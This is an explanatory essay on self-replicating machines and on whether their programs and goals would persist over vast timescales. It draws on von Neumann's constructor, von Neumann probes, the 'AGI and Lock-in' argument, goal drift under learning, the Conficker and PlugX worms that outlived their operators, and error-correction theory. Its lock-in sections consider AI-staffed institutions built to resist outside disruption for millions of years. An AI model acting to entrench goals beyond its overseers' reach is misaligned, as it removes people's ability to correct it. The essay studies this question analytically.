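# Self-replicating machines and whether their programs and goals would last indefinitely

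## What self-replicating machines are, and the argument that they would never stop

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, including its instructions, from materials around it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how the parts of such a machine would have to fit together. His lectures and manuscripts on the subject were edited and published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Engineers have since proposed self-replicating machines for mining the Moon and transforming deserts, and astronomers have argued over whether other civilisations sent some across the galaxy long ago. A spacecraft that travels to a star, builds copies of itself there and sends them on to further stars is called a von Neumann probe.

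A self-replicating machine makes a copy that can replace it when it breaks, the copy does the same, and nothing in the basic scheme ends the series. The machine's lineage (the first machine and all the copies descended from it) could still be carrying out its program long after the people who built it had died. The program is the stored instructions that each machine follows and copies into its offspring. Similar questions arise about any artificial successor, meaning an artificial system that goes on acting after its makers are gone or that replaces an earlier system. Would successors keep going for millions or trillions of years, and would they still pursue their first goals? A goal here is an outcome that a system systematically chooses its actions to bring about.

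### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it. This suggested that complexity should fall with each generation. But he also observed that animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over geological time, more complicated ones. He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, can make only simpler machines, while those above the minimum can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

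A machine that builds a copy of itself faces another problem. It needs a complete plan of itself, and if that plan is one of its parts, the plan must include a plan of the plan, which must include a further plan, and so on without end.

His solution starts with a container holding an unlimited supply of simple floating parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld or cut. A description of any machine X, written φ(X), is a chain of girders that works like punched tape, with a side piece for a one and no side piece for a zero. Three units carry out the replication.

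- The constructor, A, takes in a description φ(X), uses it up step by step, and builds X out of the floating parts.
- The copier, B, takes in any description, uses it up and turns out two fresh copies. It does not act on the contents.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in turn, ties their products together and cuts them loose.

Suppose the three units receive φ(X) for some machine X. C first has B make two copies of the description. C then has A build X, which destroys one of the copies. Finally C fastens the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. So far the units have only made some other machine and supplied it with its own plan. But A, B and C work for every X, so X may as well be A + B + C:

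(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The right side shows the parent, now without a tape, and a child with one. Arthur Burks, the book's editor, points out that if B makes three copies instead of two, parent and child both end up with a description. Both can then reproduce again, and their numbers can grow.

The machine avoids the regress by using its description in two ways. The constructor carries it out as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as data without interpreting it. Because the copier supplies the child's tape, the description has to cover only A, B and C and doesn't need to include a description of itself. The definition isn't circular either, because von Neumann specified all three units for an arbitrary X before he substituted the machine itself for X.

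He had considered a more direct method, a machine that inspects an object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds another like it. Give such a machine itself to inspect and it comes close to replicating. He set the method aside because the parts of a real machine connect in all directions and are hard to tick off, while a straight chain is easy to copy. The choice matters a good deal for how long a lineage might last. A machine that copied its own body would hand on every dent and worn bearing. A machine that works from a tape goes back to the plan in each generation, and the parent's dents are not in the plan. (Whether worn tools can still build to the plan is another matter.)

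There is one more unit, and it is the one that bears most on goals. Von Neumann added D, which can be any machine at all. With a description of A + B + C + D on its tape, the machine builds D along with everything else, in every generation. D is where a camera, a mining rig or a mission would go. He then asked what a random change does:

- A change in the body of A, B or C usually stops that machine from reproducing properly.
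- A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C gives a sterile child.
- A change in the part that covers D gives a child that reproduces perfectly well and passes on an altered unit, D′, from then on.

Damage to the copying equipment therefore tends to disappear from a lineage, but damage to whatever the copying was for does not. Nothing in the basic design changes D′ back to D, so a lineage needs some further safeguard to keep its original purpose.

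The design also assumes ready-made parts, and its first version ignores fuel and energy. Von Neumann said his approach had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that this might be the more important half.

### Taking the machine into space

*More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, traces the idea of spacecraft that reproduce to J. D. Bernal, some twenty years before these lectures. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib imagined probes that reproduce each time they cover a fixed distance, so that the sphere of probes keeps a constant density as it grows. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Freitas's own work of 1979 and 1980 as the first quantitative engineering analysis of such probes.

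In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) based his probe, REPRO, on Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an automated ship that would fly past Barnard's star without stopping. REPRO has to stop, and the fuel for braking raises its launch mass to about 10.7 million tonnes, compared with about 54,500 for Daedalus. It burns its engines for four years to reach 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years, and brakes for about four more. A 443-tonne package called SEED then lands on a small moon of a gas giant and builds an automated factory. Balloon plants in the planet's atmosphere collect about ten million tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium for the next ship. The companion paper, *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, allows 500 years to build the factory and 500 more for each new probe,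 so a generation takes about a thousand years on the ground.

Some of Freitas's inputs are rough. The Daedalus study did not specify a definite material for about 55 per cent of the non-fuel mass. Freitas guessed which elements a factory contains by averaging the United States' annual consumption from 1972 to 1976, treating the country as the world's largest factory and excluding items such as the carbon black in car tyres. He presented the result as evidence that such a machine is plausible, assuming a roughly tenfold improvement in space and manufacturing technology. It explains where the parts come from only in outline, though von Neumann attempted less.

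In the same year, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler used the probe in an argument about aliens. His machine is a universal constructor, which he defines, in a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, as a machine that can make any device, given materials and a program. He reasoned that any species able to communicate between the stars will eventually build one. The species would have to pay for only a few probes, enough to be sure that one succeeds in another solar system. After that, he wrote in a passage reprinted by Centauri Dreams (2026), probes would go to the other stars "automatically, with no further expense to the original species". They would fill the galaxy in 300 million years or less. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so the probes should already be here if anybody had started. Because they are not, Tipler concluded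 that nobody else exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman published a reply in 1983.

Estimates of the time depend on the assumed speed of the ships. Centauri Dreams gives 2 billion years for a wave of probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft, and 150,000 years for ships close to the speed of light. Universe Today puts the range at 300,000 to 20 million years. All these figures are shorter than the age of the Earth, so the argument does not depend on which is right. But it requires the machines to keep copying themselves and keep exploration as their goal for all that time, with their makers far away and perhaps extinct, and Tipler's conclusion does not address this requirement.

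He also wrote, in a passage that *More Recent Developments* quotes, that a von Neumann machine cannot become obsolete because its owners can radio it instructions for the latest devices after it arrives. That is an advantage while the owners live. But a machine that accepts new instructions can change course whenever its owners do, and it would need some way to tell their instructions from a stranger's.

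### What exists today

As of October 2026, no machine rebuilds itself wholly from raw material, though researchers have demonstrated parts of the process. Some robots made of standard modules can assemble others like themselves if someone supplies finished modules and a specially arranged workspace. 3D printers can make many of a robot's mechanical parts, but *More Recent Developments*, which covers work up to about 2020, reports that they could not yet print a complete robot unaided, including its electronics, motors and power source. The obstacle is closure, which means that the machine must be able to make all its own parts, including those of the tools it uses to make them. In some designs, the first machines avoid this obstacle by carrying a stock of microchips from home.

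Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on printing motors from lunar material, called the technology "under development and imminent" in *Self replicating probes in SETI* in 2022, but no working replicator exists yet. Programs, by contrast, have copied themselves from computer to computer for decades, and Robert Morris's worm did widespread damage across the Internet in November 1988. A successor that consists of software can therefore multiply easily wherever suitable computers exist, but people or machines still have to build those computers.

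### Probes that never change their minds

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres*, Kowald (2016), a biologist of ageing, gives the plainest statement that a probe's purpose would last. He contrasts robotic probes with living colonists, who might lose interest or decide to stay put, and writes that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". He thinks the probes would stop, because he expects their machinery to decline from one generation to the next, but he takes for granted that their program would last.

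His illustrative figures give a sense of how long the machines would have to keep going. He puts neighbouring stars 5 light years apart and has a probe travel at one hundredth of the speed of light, so each generation spends 500 years in flight and then 500 years building. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a single line of descent from one edge to the other would take about 20,000 generations and 20 million years. The machine at the far edge would be carrying out a mission that had been copied about 20,000 times, and it would never have had contact with anyone who knew what the mission was for.

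Kowald gives no argument for the remark, and he may not need one for a machine that only runs through a fixed list of steps. But such a machine could hardly do the work. *More Recent Developments* recounts that a team studying self-replicating factories for NASA in 1980 thought any machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some capacity to reprogram itself. That seems right, because a probe has to find ore on a moon nobody has surveyed, cope with breakdowns nobody foresaw, and keep this up for centuries before the first copy leaves. To do this it has to learn, and being a machine does not guarantee that it will keep its purpose as it learns, so its designers have to ensure that it does.

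### "AGI and Lock-in"

The fullest modern case that goals could survive all this is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Its subject is institutions on Earth and later in space, with no special interest in probes. It assumes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in the sense of AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given that, the three authors make three claims:

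- People could preserve highly detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment they could build institutions, staffed by AI systems in place of people, that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them or the values themselves call for a stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

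The result would be a lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less open than before. That feature could be democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion. The claim is that the method would work for many different goals, good and bad.

Forethought is more confident in some parts of this argument than in others. The claims that information can be preserved and outside disruption resisted seem solid to it. It is less sure that AI systems can be given the intended goals and that those goals can be kept from drifting. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but admits that it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. It finds stability for millions of years on Earth easiest to believe in, because an institution that accepts complete stagnation meets few novel situations. Leaving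 alien civilisations aside, it thinks it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

The authors present these as claims about what is feasible, not as forecasts. They say little about whether people would want such an institution. They also accept that, even if deliberate lock-in is possible, one could reasonably expect extinction, evolution towards maximal reproduction, or a general convergence on the same moral views.

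Their one argument about likelihood is that a civilisation with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one, given enough time. With an illustrative chance of one in a million per year, the probability of staying out for ten million years is about 1 in 22,000. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero and that a civilisation cannot leave a stable state once it has entered one. The second assumption is the one in dispute.

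### The six premises

Kowald and Tipler suppose that probes would keep to their task, with little argument. The Forethought authors argue at length, for the weaker conclusion that institutions could keep to theirs. Between them they supply the pieces of a complete argument, the persistence argument:

1. Instructions can pass from copy to copy without lasting error. Mistakes may happen, so long as something finds and repairs them.
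2. Each generation can rebuild its machinery to the same standard as the last.
3. Altered copies do not displace faithful ones, whether by multiplying faster or by any other route.
4. Goals survive learning and redesign, so that a system which gains knowledge, or builds a better version of itself, still aims at the same things.
5. Rivals with other goals do not displace the lineage.
6. Matter and energy suffice.

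Therefore the first goals govern what successors do for as long as resources last.

Nobody claims that resources are infinite, so the argument does not conclude that the machines would literally never stop, as the popular version says. Its conclusion is still a very strong claim, and it depends on every premise. If six independent premises each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 53 per cent. The premises are also harder to satisfy over longer periods, because a weakness too slight to notice in ten generations may determine the outcome over 20,000.

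They do not affect every kind of machine equally. Learning poses little risk to a simple replicator with a fixed program, since it does not learn, but surroundings that its program does not cover pose a great risk. The reverse is true for a machine with something like human intelligence. Competition is less of a threat to an institution that governs a whole planet with no rivals left than to a line of probes scattered over thousands of light years, out of reach of any common authority.

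The outcome also depends on which premise fails. The successors and their goals both end if the machinery declines or the energy runs out. But if altered copies take over, learning shifts the goals, or a rival lineage wins, machines may well last as long as they would have if every premise had held, while pursuing goals that the first makers never chose.

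## Whether the same program means the same behaviour

Kowald's claim that probes would never question their mission treats a machine's program, behaviour and goal as if they always persisted or changed together. Behaviour is what the machine does, which depends on its memory and surroundings as well as its program. Many machines have a program and behave in regular ways without having a goal. Perfect copying, the first premise of the persistence argument, would preserve the program but not necessarily the behaviour or the goal. In everyday technology, machines running the same program often behave differently.

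A spam filter that adjusts itself to the mail it receives will block different messages after a year even if nobody touches its code, so its behaviour changes while its program stays the same. Conversely, when an engineer rewrites a payroll system in a new programming language, almost none of the old code survives, but the same people receive the same pay. Programmers who replace a chess program's search method change both its code and the way it plays, but its goal is still checkmate.

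An automatic lighthouse outside a closed harbour has the same controller and flashes as it always did, but no ships come. Its purpose, which belonged to the harbour authority, has gone. The lamp never had a goal in the sense used here. A maker's purpose can therefore disappear without any change inside the machine, and a record of its workings would show no fault.

### What a finite memory implies

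Any real computer has a finite memory. If everything it stores, including its program, comes to n bits, each a zero or a one, it has at most 2^n possible states. Such a machine must eventually stop or repeat itself if it is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its next one, and closed, meaning that nothing outside affects it.

Over 2^n + 1 successive moments, at least one state must occur twice, because there are more moments than states. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, so the machine repeats the same cycle from then on. If the cycle consists of a single state, the machine has halted.

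A machine with three bits has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose it adds one at each step, except that 5 leads back to 3. If it starts at 0, it goes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3 and so on. It passes through states 0, 1 and 2 once, then repeats 3, 4 and 5 forever.

A machine that repeats a cycle forever can't drift away from it, which seems to favour persistence. But the cycle may not include anything the machine's makers wanted. For example, a fault could make a probe restart every few seconds. The argument also doesn't show whether a given machine will halt or cycle.

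The limit is also far too high to be of much use. A machine with 300 bits of memory, fewer than 40 bytes, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, and at a billion steps per second it would need more than 10^73 years to visit them all. A simple 95-bit counter running at that speed could go for a trillion years without repeating a state. Many programs fall into a cycle almost at once, but finite memory does not guarantee that they will within any period that matters here.

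A replicating machine isn't a closed system in any case. It takes in ore, sunlight and signals, which also affect its next state, so the same internal state can lead to different results on different occasions. Counting the surroundings as part of the system would restore the argument, but n would then have to cover every detail of a moon and of whatever falls on it. Chance events, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, also break the assumption of determinism.

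Replication also adds memory. If a machine with n bits builds a copy and the two exchange messages, the pair has up to 2^(2n) joint states. This limit rises as the lineage grows, and stops rising only if the supply of matter and energy halts the growth. So finite memory gives no good reason to expect replicators to keep doing the same thing, or to stop.

### A program that stays fixed while it learns

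The hard case for anyone who relies on exact copying is a fixed program that learns. It can be written as two rules, where m is the machine's memory, x is what it observes and a is what it does:

a = f(m, x)

new m = g(m, x)

The rule f determines the action, and the rule g updates the memory. Engineers could preserve both rules perfectly for a million years, but the memory would still change, and the actions would change with it.

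Suppose two probes carry identical programs for mining iron. Each probe digs ten loads from ridges and ten from craters, compares the average yields, then digs mostly at the better kind of site, with an occasional load from the other kind as a check. One probe lands on a moon where the ridges are richer in iron, and the other lands on a moon where the craters are. Within a few dozen loads, the first is digging mostly on ridges and the second mostly in craters, although their programs are still identical.

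Here the learning is harmless, because both machines still aim at iron and have only found different ways to get it. Whether learning changes only a machine's methods depends on how the machine is built. Forethought accepts that error correction could preserve a statement of values without loss, but that drift would still be possible because a capable system must keep learning facts and revising its rules of thumb. If its goals are stored in a separate component, the learning may not affect them. People seem to hold their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and in a machine built like that, experience might change the goals as well as the methods.

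Whether behaviour stays the same also depends on whether a parent passes on what it has learned. In von Neumann's design, the tape contains nothing the parent has learned, so the lineage returns to its original behaviour in every generation. That is useful if the aim is stability, but every probe has to rediscover what its ancestors already knew about mining moons. A probe's behaviour can also still change within its lifetime, and on Kowald's schedule a probe spends 500 years building at each stop.

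Designers might instead have the parent write its memory onto the child's tape. The lineage then accumulates experience, and after 20,000 generations the unchanged part of the program might explain very little of what the machines do. More accurate copying wouldn't prevent this, because a perfect copier would reproduce the altered memory as faithfully as the original rules.

The boundary between program and memory isn't sharp. A learned table of good digging sites is data, but if a machine consults it before every load, the table is in effect part of its program. Anyone who promises that a successor's program will never change should say which parts of its storage the promise covers.

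### Executing steps and pursuing an outcome

Some machines carry out a sequence of steps, while others pursue an outcome and change their methods when the usual ones fail. An observer may not be able to tell them apart until something blocks the usual method.

The standard illustration is a digger wasp of the genus Sphex. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent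 but is mechanical.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also tested a second colony of the same species. After two or three trials, those wasps dragged the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result with a related species around 1900. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' finding, although one of the books he listed as references, probably his source, gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

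In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places around the burrow entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in from a new position. Five stopped searching for the prey, and the other four did not finish for other reasons. So the loop is common, but it isn't a fixed property of the animal.

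The repeated visit may also have a purpose. Walter Teschner, who studied digger wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some enter the burrow to turn round, so that they come out facing the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey helped keep it from getting stuck in the tunnel. A wasp that is rigid at one step can be flexible at others. In a related species that looped up to twenty times, wasps could inspect several nests and remember how much food each one needed, sometimes until the next day.

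Teschner also watched a wasp, number 91 in his records, whose caterpillar kept sliding down a steep slope before she could pull it in. She failed six times with her usual method. On the seventh, she took hold of the caterpillar by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the opening, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it inside. Changing her method to reach the same outcome is what one would expect of a system that pursues a goal.

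Even that isn't conclusive, because a longer routine that tries a different grip after several failures would have produced the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to set many different obstacles and see whether each new method suited the obstacle. The distinction is probably one of degree, and a single system can fall on different sides of it in different parts of its work.

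Biologists draw a related distinction between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. Natural selection favoured wasps whose routines produced more surviving offspring, but a wasp carries out the routines without calculating how many descendants she will have. Both descriptions predict much the same behaviour in the surroundings where the routines evolved, but different behaviour when the surroundings change. For example, a taste for sugar served people's ancestors well when sugar was scarce, but many people now eat enough of it to harm their health.

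A probe could be in the same position. To learn about the galaxy, its makers might give it routines for surveying, mining and launching copies. The probe might keep running all of them after everyone who received its reports had died. An observer would say that it had kept to its mission, and it would have, in the sense that it was still executing the steps. But a probe whose goal was to inform its makers would have to do something different at that point, even if only to look for someone else who could use the reports.

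### Worms that outlived their operators

Some computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have persisted after their makers had finished with them. The best documented is Conficker, which appeared in November 2008 and infected computers running Microsoft Windows. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) gives its history. Infected machines regularly contacted certain internet addresses for new instructions. Early in 2009, an industry group began to register or block those addresses and redirected the machines' requests to a sinkhole, a server that logs requests but sends no instructions.

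Two mistakes by the group in March 2009 let the operators reach some of the machines again. In April these machines installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for between $50 and $100, and nearly a million people bought it. This program corresponds to von Neumann's extra unit D, the part that the copying was for, but it arrived by message after the copying was done. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud in 2011. By then the operators had lost most of the network, and they abandoned it.

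The worm kept running. eWeek reported that on 28 October 2009 the industry group's tracking systems were receiving calls from more than 7 million internet addresses. In 2015, six years after the sinkhole began, Asghari and colleagues reported that nearly a million machines were still infected. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* reports over 600,000 addresses. According to Dark Reading's *Conficker*, the security company Trend Micro blocked the worm about 290,000 times in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in part of 2017.

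These figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to join them in a single curve. Trend Micro counted failed attempts. The sinkhole recorded addresses, 120 million of them in 2013, but one infected computer can appear under many addresses because many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, in Germany typically every 24 hours. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but it is enough to measure how fast the infection declined.

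The number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by a fairly constant percentage each year. In the median country it fell by 37 per cent a year, halving about every 18 months. If a population of a million infected machines kept shrinking at that rate, only one would remain after about thirty years. National clean-up campaigns made no visible difference, perhaps because internet providers saw little point in removing a worm that nobody controlled. Its copies disappeared mostly as owners gradually cleaned or replaced their computers.

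Conficker's program persisted, as did two of its behaviours, copying itself and calling for instructions. Its purpose of making money for its operators disappeared. The worm could not detect this or find another way to make money, because the operators had handled that part of the work themselves. It is a clear case of a program running without a goal, but weak evidence about very long periods, since the worm ran on computers that other people built, powered and repaired.

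PlugX, a spying program, shows another way a program can lose its purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* states, citing court documents, that the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop one version of it. The group used it to control computers and steal information from them. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* dates PlugX's ability to copy itself to 2020. Every known sample of the self-copying variant contacted the same internet address, which the French security company Sekoia bought for $7 in September 2023.

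Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million addresses contacted Sekoia's server, with between 90,000 and 100,000 doing so on any one day. SecurityWeek described the network as still active although its operators had lost control of it. In *Unplugging PlugX*, the Sekoia researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) wrote that it could be considered dead, but warned that anyone who took over the server could send the infected computers new commands. The copies could not distinguish the people who had commissioned them from anyone else who controlled the server, so a new owner could have given the whole network a new purpose without changing the worm's program.

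Sekoia found that one of PlugX's commands made the program delete itself. French authorities led an international operation to use the command, and The Hacker News (2024) reported that Sekoia had sent 59,475 removal instructions to 5,539 addresses under a legal framework covering ten countries. In the United States, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by 3 January 2025. Copies may survive on machines that are not connected to the internet. The deleted copies could be removed this way because their program was intact, including the code for deleting itself on command. Tipler's probes would take new instructions by radio, so it could be possible to remove them in the same way.

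## Copying the instructions without error

The first premise of the persistence argument, on copying instructions, has the most mathematical support of the six. A machine with a moderate amount of spare storage could keep a very long program intact for a trillion years, provided its faults are mostly independent of one another and its repair system works. Those two conditions are much less certain than the arithmetic.

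### How an unrepaired memory decays

Cosmic rays, heat and ageing materials occasionally turn a stored zero into a one, or the reverse. If nothing repairs the damage, the memory decays in a way that von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, described with a simple formula. Suppose each bit has a chance ε of flipping in any year, and let ρ(s) be the chance that a bit is correct after s years. Then

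ρ(s + 1) = (1 − ε) ρ(s) + ε (1 − ρ(s))

because a bit is correct next year if it is correct now and stays put, or if it is wrong now and flips back. For a bit that starts out correct, this gives

ρ(s) = ½ + ½ (1 − 2ε)^s

If a bit has a one in a thousand chance (ε) of flipping each year, it has a 57 per cent chance of being correct after 1,000 years. After 5,000 years the chance is 50.002 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. Von Neumann called such contents irrelevant, which is worse than incorrect, because if every bit were wrong, a reader could recover the message by reversing them all.

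Making extra copies and leaving them alone only delays the loss of the instructions, because the copies decay too. The remedy is to compare the copies while most are still right and overwrite any that disagree with the majority.

### Twenty-five copies for a billion years

Suppose a machine stores 25 copies of its program, which is 10^15 bits long, or about 125 terabytes. Each stored bit has a 10^-3 chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than in ordinary computer memory. Once a year, the machine compares the 25 copies of each bit and writes the majority value back into all of them.

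The machine loses a bit for good only if at least 13 of its 25 copies flip in the same year. There are C(25,13), or about 5.2 million, ways to choose 13 copies, and any particular 13 all flip with probability 10^-39. The chance of losing a given bit in a given year is therefore about 5 × 10^-33. Over a billion years, 10^15 bits go through 10^24 yearly votes, so the chance of any lasting error in the program is about 5 × 10^-9, or one in 200 million.

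| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit in a year | Expected losses in the whole program over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^-8 | 10^16 |
| 15 | 6 × 10^-21 | 6,400 |
| 21 | 4 × 10^-28 | 0.0004 |
| 25 | 5 × 10^-33 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| 27 | 2 × 10^-35 | 2 × 10^-11 |

Keeping 27 copies instead of 25 takes 8 per cent more storage and makes a loss about 260 times less likely. With 27 copies, the chance of any lasting error over a trillion years is about 2 × 10^-8.

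The machine has to vote on each bit separately. By the end of the first year, each copy contains about a trillion wrong bits, so a machine that compared whole copies would find 25 different versions, none of them correct. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, the computer scientist Peter Gács makes the same point about computers. Running two side by side and occasionally comparing their results does not help, because both will probably have gone wrong between comparisons, so the correction has to happen in every part of the machine.

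Repair by majority vote also has to happen often. If one of Kowald's probes switched off its repair system for its 500-year flight, at the error rate assumed here, most copies of nearly 3 per cent of its bits would be wrong on arrival, and no later vote could recover those bits. Copying the program into a new probe is a much smaller risk. If each copying flipped one bit in a thousand, and the new machine repaired its copies by majority vote before it started work, 20,000 generations of copying would add only about 10^-13 to the chance of a lasting error.

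These figures are for one line of machines. If 100 billion machines each kept 25 copies of such a program for a billion years, the expected total would be about 500 lasting errors. With 31 copies each, it would fall to about 3 × 10^-5. A large population therefore needs only slightly more redundancy. The extra copies are necessary because one altered machine could matter a great deal if it multiplied.

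### A reader's question about a petabyte

Forethought links to a similar calculation from a comment exchange on *AGI and Lock-in*. A reader accepted that redundancy is very efficient in principle, but pointed out that any fixed amount of it will let errors through over a long enough period. The question was then how much longer a petabyte of data would have to be to keep the chance of an error over a billion years below 1 per cent.

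One of the authors answered with a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, roughly 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day, and assumed a majority vote once a day. Five versions of each bit were then enough. To cover larger accidents, such as an earthquake that smashes a drive or a person who deletes the wrong file, the author added five separate sites. If each site had a one in a thousand chance of losing its data on any day, and the others replaced the data within a day, the chance that all five would ever fail together in a billion years was about 0.04 per cent. Five versions at five sites make 25 in all. (The match with the 25 copies above is a coincidence, since the error rates and repair intervals are different.)

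Error correction can preserve the instructions if a working civilisation supplies power and replaces old hardware. A sealed archive that nobody touches for a billion years is harder to preserve, because its storage medium must not age. If a whole magnetic disk loses its magnetism, error correction cannot recover the data.

The reader then asked whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for redundancy would be at a disadvantage against rivals. The author replied that it would be if it protected every bit it used, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage. That seems right, because most of what a computer stores is temporary and a lineage has to protect only what it cannot recreate.

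The crucial files might still be large. Forethought argues that a written statement of values leaves too much open, just as nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral problems created by new technology. It suggests storing whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant, so that later generations could ask them new questions. A stored mind would be a longer string of bits, but the same error correction would work on it.

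### Shannon's theorem

Repeating everything 25 times is a wasteful way to protect a message. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming published a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data. A diagram of the code has three overlapping circles, with one data bit where all three meet and one in each region that only two share. Each circle also contains its own check bit, set so that the number of ones in the circle is even. If a single bit flips, that number becomes odd in every circle containing the bit. Each of the seven bits lies in a different combination of circles, so the circles with odd counts identify the bit to flip back. This code can correct any single error using seven bits in total, while storing three copies of the four data bits would take 12.

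*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, had already established the limit on such savings. A channel is anything that carries a message and may corrupt it on the way, so a memory is a channel from the present to the future. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, C. A sender who transmits at a rate below C can make the error rate as small as desired by encoding the message in long enough blocks, without increasing the proportion of redundancy. No code can do this at rates above C.

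His example is a channel that carries 1,000 bits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. One might guess a capacity of 990 bits per second, but the receiver does not know which ten are wrong, and that uncertainty costs more than the ten bits do. If p is the chance of an error, the capacity per bit sent is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 0.919, or 919 bits per second. For the storage example, where p is 10^-3 between repairs, it is about 0.989, so in principle about 1.2 per cent extra storage could replace the 24 extra copies.

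Shannon proved that good codes exist without saying how to build one. He showed that the average error rate over a large collection of random codes was small, so at least one of them must have an error rate that small. Engineers have since found practical codes that come close to his limit. But the theorem assumes that the decoder makes no mistakes, which is not guaranteed in a machine that has to last a billion years.

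### Repair systems that make mistakes

The yearly vote assumed a perfect voter. A single imperfect voter that wrote its result into all 25 copies would be a serious weakness, because it would have to get 10^24 votes right over a billion years and any mistake would be permanent.

A better design gives each copy its own voter. Each of the 25 voters reads all the copies but writes to only one, so a mistake corrupts one bit in one copy, and the next vote repairs it like any other flipped bit. If every voter got one bit in a thousand wrong, the effective error rate would roughly double, and the chance of a lasting error over a billion years would rise from 5 × 10^-9 to about 4 × 10^-5. Adding four more copies would bring that chance back below 5 × 10^-9.

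Engineers have studied memories like this since Taylor's *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968). In his scheme, which Kuznetsov later refined, the correcting circuits are as unreliable as the storage. *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* (2007) assumes that gates fail independently and that a gate that fails at one moment may work at the next. *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008) describes a memory in which a noisy network decodes the stored bits at every step and writes them back. The amount of hardware per bit stays fixed however large the memory grows. The minimum amount needed was still an open problem then, so nobody could guarantee that a memory of faulty parts would get down to Shannon's 1.2 per cent.

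A machine must also run its program, and errors in one step spread to the next. Von Neumann's lectures of 1952 dealt with this as well. He supposed that three copies of a machine each give a wrong answer with probability η, and that a majority organ, a part that takes the most common of the three answers, itself fails with probability ε. The combined answer is then wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

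If the parts' error rate, ε, is less than 1/6, repeating the process brings the output's error rate to a stable level slightly above ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the output's error rate approaches one half, which is no better than chance. In the strict version of the argument, the limit on ε is much lower, at 0.73 per cent. The method also required an impractical number of parts, because it tripled the hardware at every step. A calculation 160 steps long would have needed about 2 × 10^76 parts.

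His practical scheme carried each signal on a bundle of wires. If at least 93 per cent of the wires were on, the signal meant yes, and if at most 7 per cent were on, it meant no. Anything in between was a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffled the wires and pushed the bundle back towards all on or all off. In the simplest version, which has perfect majority organs, a bundle with 10 per cent of its wires wrong has 2.8 per cent wrong after one restoring stage and 0.2 per cent after two. The shuffling matters because wires with a common history tend to make the same mistakes, which could outvote the correct signal.

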